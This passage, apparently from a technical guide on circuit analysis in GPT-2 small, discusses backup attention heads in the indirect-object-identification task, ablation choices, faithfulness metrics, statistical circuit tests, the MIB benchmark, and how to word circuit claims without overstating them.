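| What carries the behaviour in the intact model? | Measure direct effects without removing anything | Mainly heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 |
| What is enough to produce it? | Run a subset with the rest ablated | Those three heads plus ten earlier ones, but also the whole model without those three |
| What would have to go to stop it? | Remove groups from the full model | More than the three name movers and the eight documented backups |

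"Mainly" is accurate in the first row because the eight backups contribute a little even in the intact model. The 13 heads in the second row are Wang and colleagues' naive circuit, which excludes the backups.

The third answer is the least complete. Removing all eleven heads leaves about half of the margin on the prompts that Gong and colleagues used. The four S-inhibition heads, one step earlier, may be a better target, because removing only those four reduces the margin by at least 1.1, nearly as much as removing all eleven.

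### Report direct and total effects together

The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28, so they would look dispensable if we measured only total effects. We would miss the S-inhibition heads if we measured only direct effects, because those heads act through other heads.

Every head's direct effect can be computed from one intact run, but measuring exact total effects requires a separate ablation run for each component. Explaining a gap between the two also requires comparing the later parts of the model before and after the ablation.

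### Remove groups as well as single parts

Group removals reveal OR gates, which single removals miss. Measuring connections one at a time can also produce poor circuits. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. With 1,000 connections, circuits built from single-prompt scores recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI, compared with about 65% for a circuit built from scores averaged over many prompts. They blame noisy gradients and the fact that the combined effect of several connections isn't the sum of their individual effects.

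The number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. Researchers therefore have to use other evidence to choose which groups to test, such as whether the heads attend to the same word, and should list the groups they tried.

### Search again after a removal

Repeating the search on the damaged model helps avoid calling the first circuit the only one. Wang and colleagues did this by hand, and conditional co-ablation does it automatically.

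*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports an unsuccessful search for a backup and includes a useful control. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did much less damage. Without this control, the failed search would be weak evidence against a backup, because removing any 20 connections might have broken the model.

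The second search can miss the same kinds of components as the first. If two backups can each replace the missing part, a method that tests one connection at a time may miss both. Each round of removal also takes the model further from any state it enters in normal use. A head found this way is part of the answer to the removal question, but the claim that it carries the behaviour needs separate evidence, such as its direct effect in the intact model.

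### Test completeness under knockouts

This step catches circuits like the naive one, which match the intact model but not the damaged one.

There are too many subsets to test them all, and random sampling can miss large mismatches. For the full IOI circuit, random subsets gave only small mismatches, but the greedy search found one nearly as large as the model's normal margin. A paper that calls a circuit complete should therefore report the search method, the number of subsets tried and the worst mismatch found.

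### State the ablation and what stays connected

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- how finely the researcher divides the model
- whether the ablation applies to components, connections or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether the ablation destroys or restores the normal signal
- whether it applies to the circuit or to everything else

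The seven earlier studies they compared used seven different combinations. Scores from different combinations may measure different tasks. For instance, an IOI circuit tested with zero ablation needs to include the parts that make the model output a name at all, but one tested with mean ablation over similar prompts does not.

Some testing choices have a right answer. If a claim names connections, the test should keep only those connections, because keeping whole components can hide large gaps, as it did for the copying core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Reporting these choices takes almost no effort, but checking whether a result holds under other reasonable choices multiplies the number of runs.

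Averages need care too. For some single prompts, Miller and colleagues measured IOI faithfulness in the tens of thousands of percent, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The usual score is

f = [L(C) − L(corrupted)] / [L(M) − L(corrupted)],

where L is performance, C the circuit, M the model, and "corrupted" the model's run on the altered prompt. It explodes when the model performs almost equally well on both prompts. In one example from Wu and Barez, the model scores −0.04 on the normal prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 0.10. The formula gives about 2.15, as if the circuit did twice what the model does.

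Their replacement is

NDF = 1 − min(|L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(corrupted)|, 1).

It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 here because the circuit's score differs from the model's by more than the corruption changes the model's score. These bounds make averages more stable, but a circuit that just reaches the cut-off gets the same zero as one that is much further off.

### Statistical tests and their successors

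Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model on roughly half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
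- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a randomly added path.

Two circuits compiled from written programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The circuits for IOI and greater-than (completing a range of years) failed all three.

A circuit can fail the equivalence test while staying close to the model, because the test counts how often one outscores the other and ignores the margin. A circuit that always scored 0.01 logits below the model would fail. The independence result is more relevant to backups, since it shows that something related to the task remains outside the IOI circuit, though not that this remainder can do the task. Passing either test is also limited evidence, because a circuit passes when the data do not show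 a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss one.

The original minimality test, by Wang and colleagues, first removes a set of other parts so that a backup can show its effect. Shi and colleagues instead remove one connection from an otherwise whole circuit, so a connection with a working substitute looks unnecessary. They could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections without much change in faithfulness, but some of these connections may matter when other parts are damaged.

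They also found that the IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from arbitrary. But on the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the entire model with replacement values from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating only the circuit. A large drop after removing a circuit is therefore, on its own, poor evidence of the circuit's quality.

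Later work has focused on whether a repeated search would return the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and notes that papers rarely report the estimate's uncertainty. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a procedure with stability guarantees. Its circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973 across 40 random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet classes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead proves that a circuit stays within a set distance of the model for every input in a small neighbourhood. This takes longer than testing sampled inputs but yields circuits of similar size.

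Neither guarantee covers removing components. If two routes are interchangeable, a search that always keeps the same one is stable but still misses the other.

### Scores from an altered model

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2024 work on faithfulness by testing whether the score identifies the better of two equal-sized circuits. It counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the intact model's answer on new prompts, or a valid answer in the greater-than task. It compared this ranking with one based on how closely each circuit matched the model's output probabilities.

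Across four search methods and four language tasks, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs under resample ablation. The average loss in those cases was only about 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, so most errors were between circuits of similar quality. Zero ablation did much worse in a test with deliberately altered greater-than circuits, with an error rate of 53.4% compared with 4.4% for resampling. Part of this gap arises because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better.

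The researchers argue that a score can favour the worse circuit because ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. They chose 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. This corrected 96 of the rankings on new prompts. In 60 cases, the smallest level of restoration they tried was enough, typically 17 connections into a single component.

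They tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, so chance probably produced some of the corrections. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show how many. Still, the result is good evidence that a few missing signals can determine which circuit looks better.

The altered inputs can also activate a backup, as in the standby model. Papers could report how much each kept component's output differs from its value in the intact run.

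### How the MIB benchmark treats redundant parts

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for methods that find circuits. It computes the score f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. Leaving out parts that oppose the answer can push f above 1, and CMD penalises this too.

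Neither number involves removing the same parts from both the circuit and the model, so a method gets no credit for finding a backup and can even score worse for it. Suppose two routes each use 10% of the connections, either route alone gives f = 1, and an incomplete route gives f = 0. A method that ranks all of one route first gets a CMD of 0.1. A method that ranks the two routes' connections equally gets a worse score of nearly 0.2, although its ranking better describes a model that uses both.

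The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, where the score depends on finding the right connections. Redundant connections count as correct only if the designers built them in.

MIB's results give another reason to test components in groups. Measuring every connection's effect exactly, one at a time, gave a CMD (lower is better) of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where random circuits scored 0.72. EAP-IG, which approximates those effects, scored 0.02 in the same Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues point out that effects measured separately may not predict the effect of ablating connections together, though they also used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow.

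### Removing a capability

Suppose a developer tries to stop GPT-2 small from completing IOI sentences correctly by setting the output weights of the three name movers to zero. This is the same as zero-ablating those heads on every input, so the ablation results of Gong and colleagues apply directly. In the intact model, the margin is 2.57, which makes the correct name about 13 times as probable as the wrong one. After the weights are zeroed, the correct name is still about 10 times as probable. In the three smallest Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, removing the heads that retrieve the name slightly raised the margin.

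Deleting the eight backups as well lowers the ratio to about 3.6, which weakens the behaviour but doesn't remove it. Deleting more heads risks damage elsewhere. Gong and colleagues measured the change in predictions on unrelated text as a KL divergence, where 0 means no change. It was 0.09 after they removed the name movers and the documented backups. It was 0.47 after they instead removed the name movers and the eight heads that had the largest effects once the name movers were gone.

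These experiments delete heads without retraining the model. Retraining could weaken the backups along with the primary heads, or it could teach the model to rely more on the backups. A developer therefore can't conclude that an edit worked just because it changed the right heads. The developer has to test the behaviour in the edited model, including on new phrasings, and search that model again for parts that have taken over.

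### Two ways to word the claim

An overstated claim about the naive IOI circuit might read:

> GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with a 13-head circuit that ends in heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The circuit matches the model's margin to within 3%, so deleting these three heads removes the ability.

The 3% figure is accurate, but it shows only that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The claim uses it to conclude that the three heads are necessary, which the knockout contradicts. It also names neither the prompts nor the ablation. A properly limited version would be:

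> On IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 make the largest positive direct contributions to the margin in intact GPT-2 small. Together with ten earlier heads, they come within about 0.1 of the model's margin of 3.56 when we keep whole heads at chosen token positions, replace all other head outputs with their averages and leave the MLPs running. The three heads are not necessary for the behaviour, since removing them from the full model lowers the margin by only 5%. Other heads compensate by copying the name more or suppressing it less. The 13-head circuit omits these responses and fails the completeness test. We have not found a set of name-copying heads whose removal stops the behaviour.
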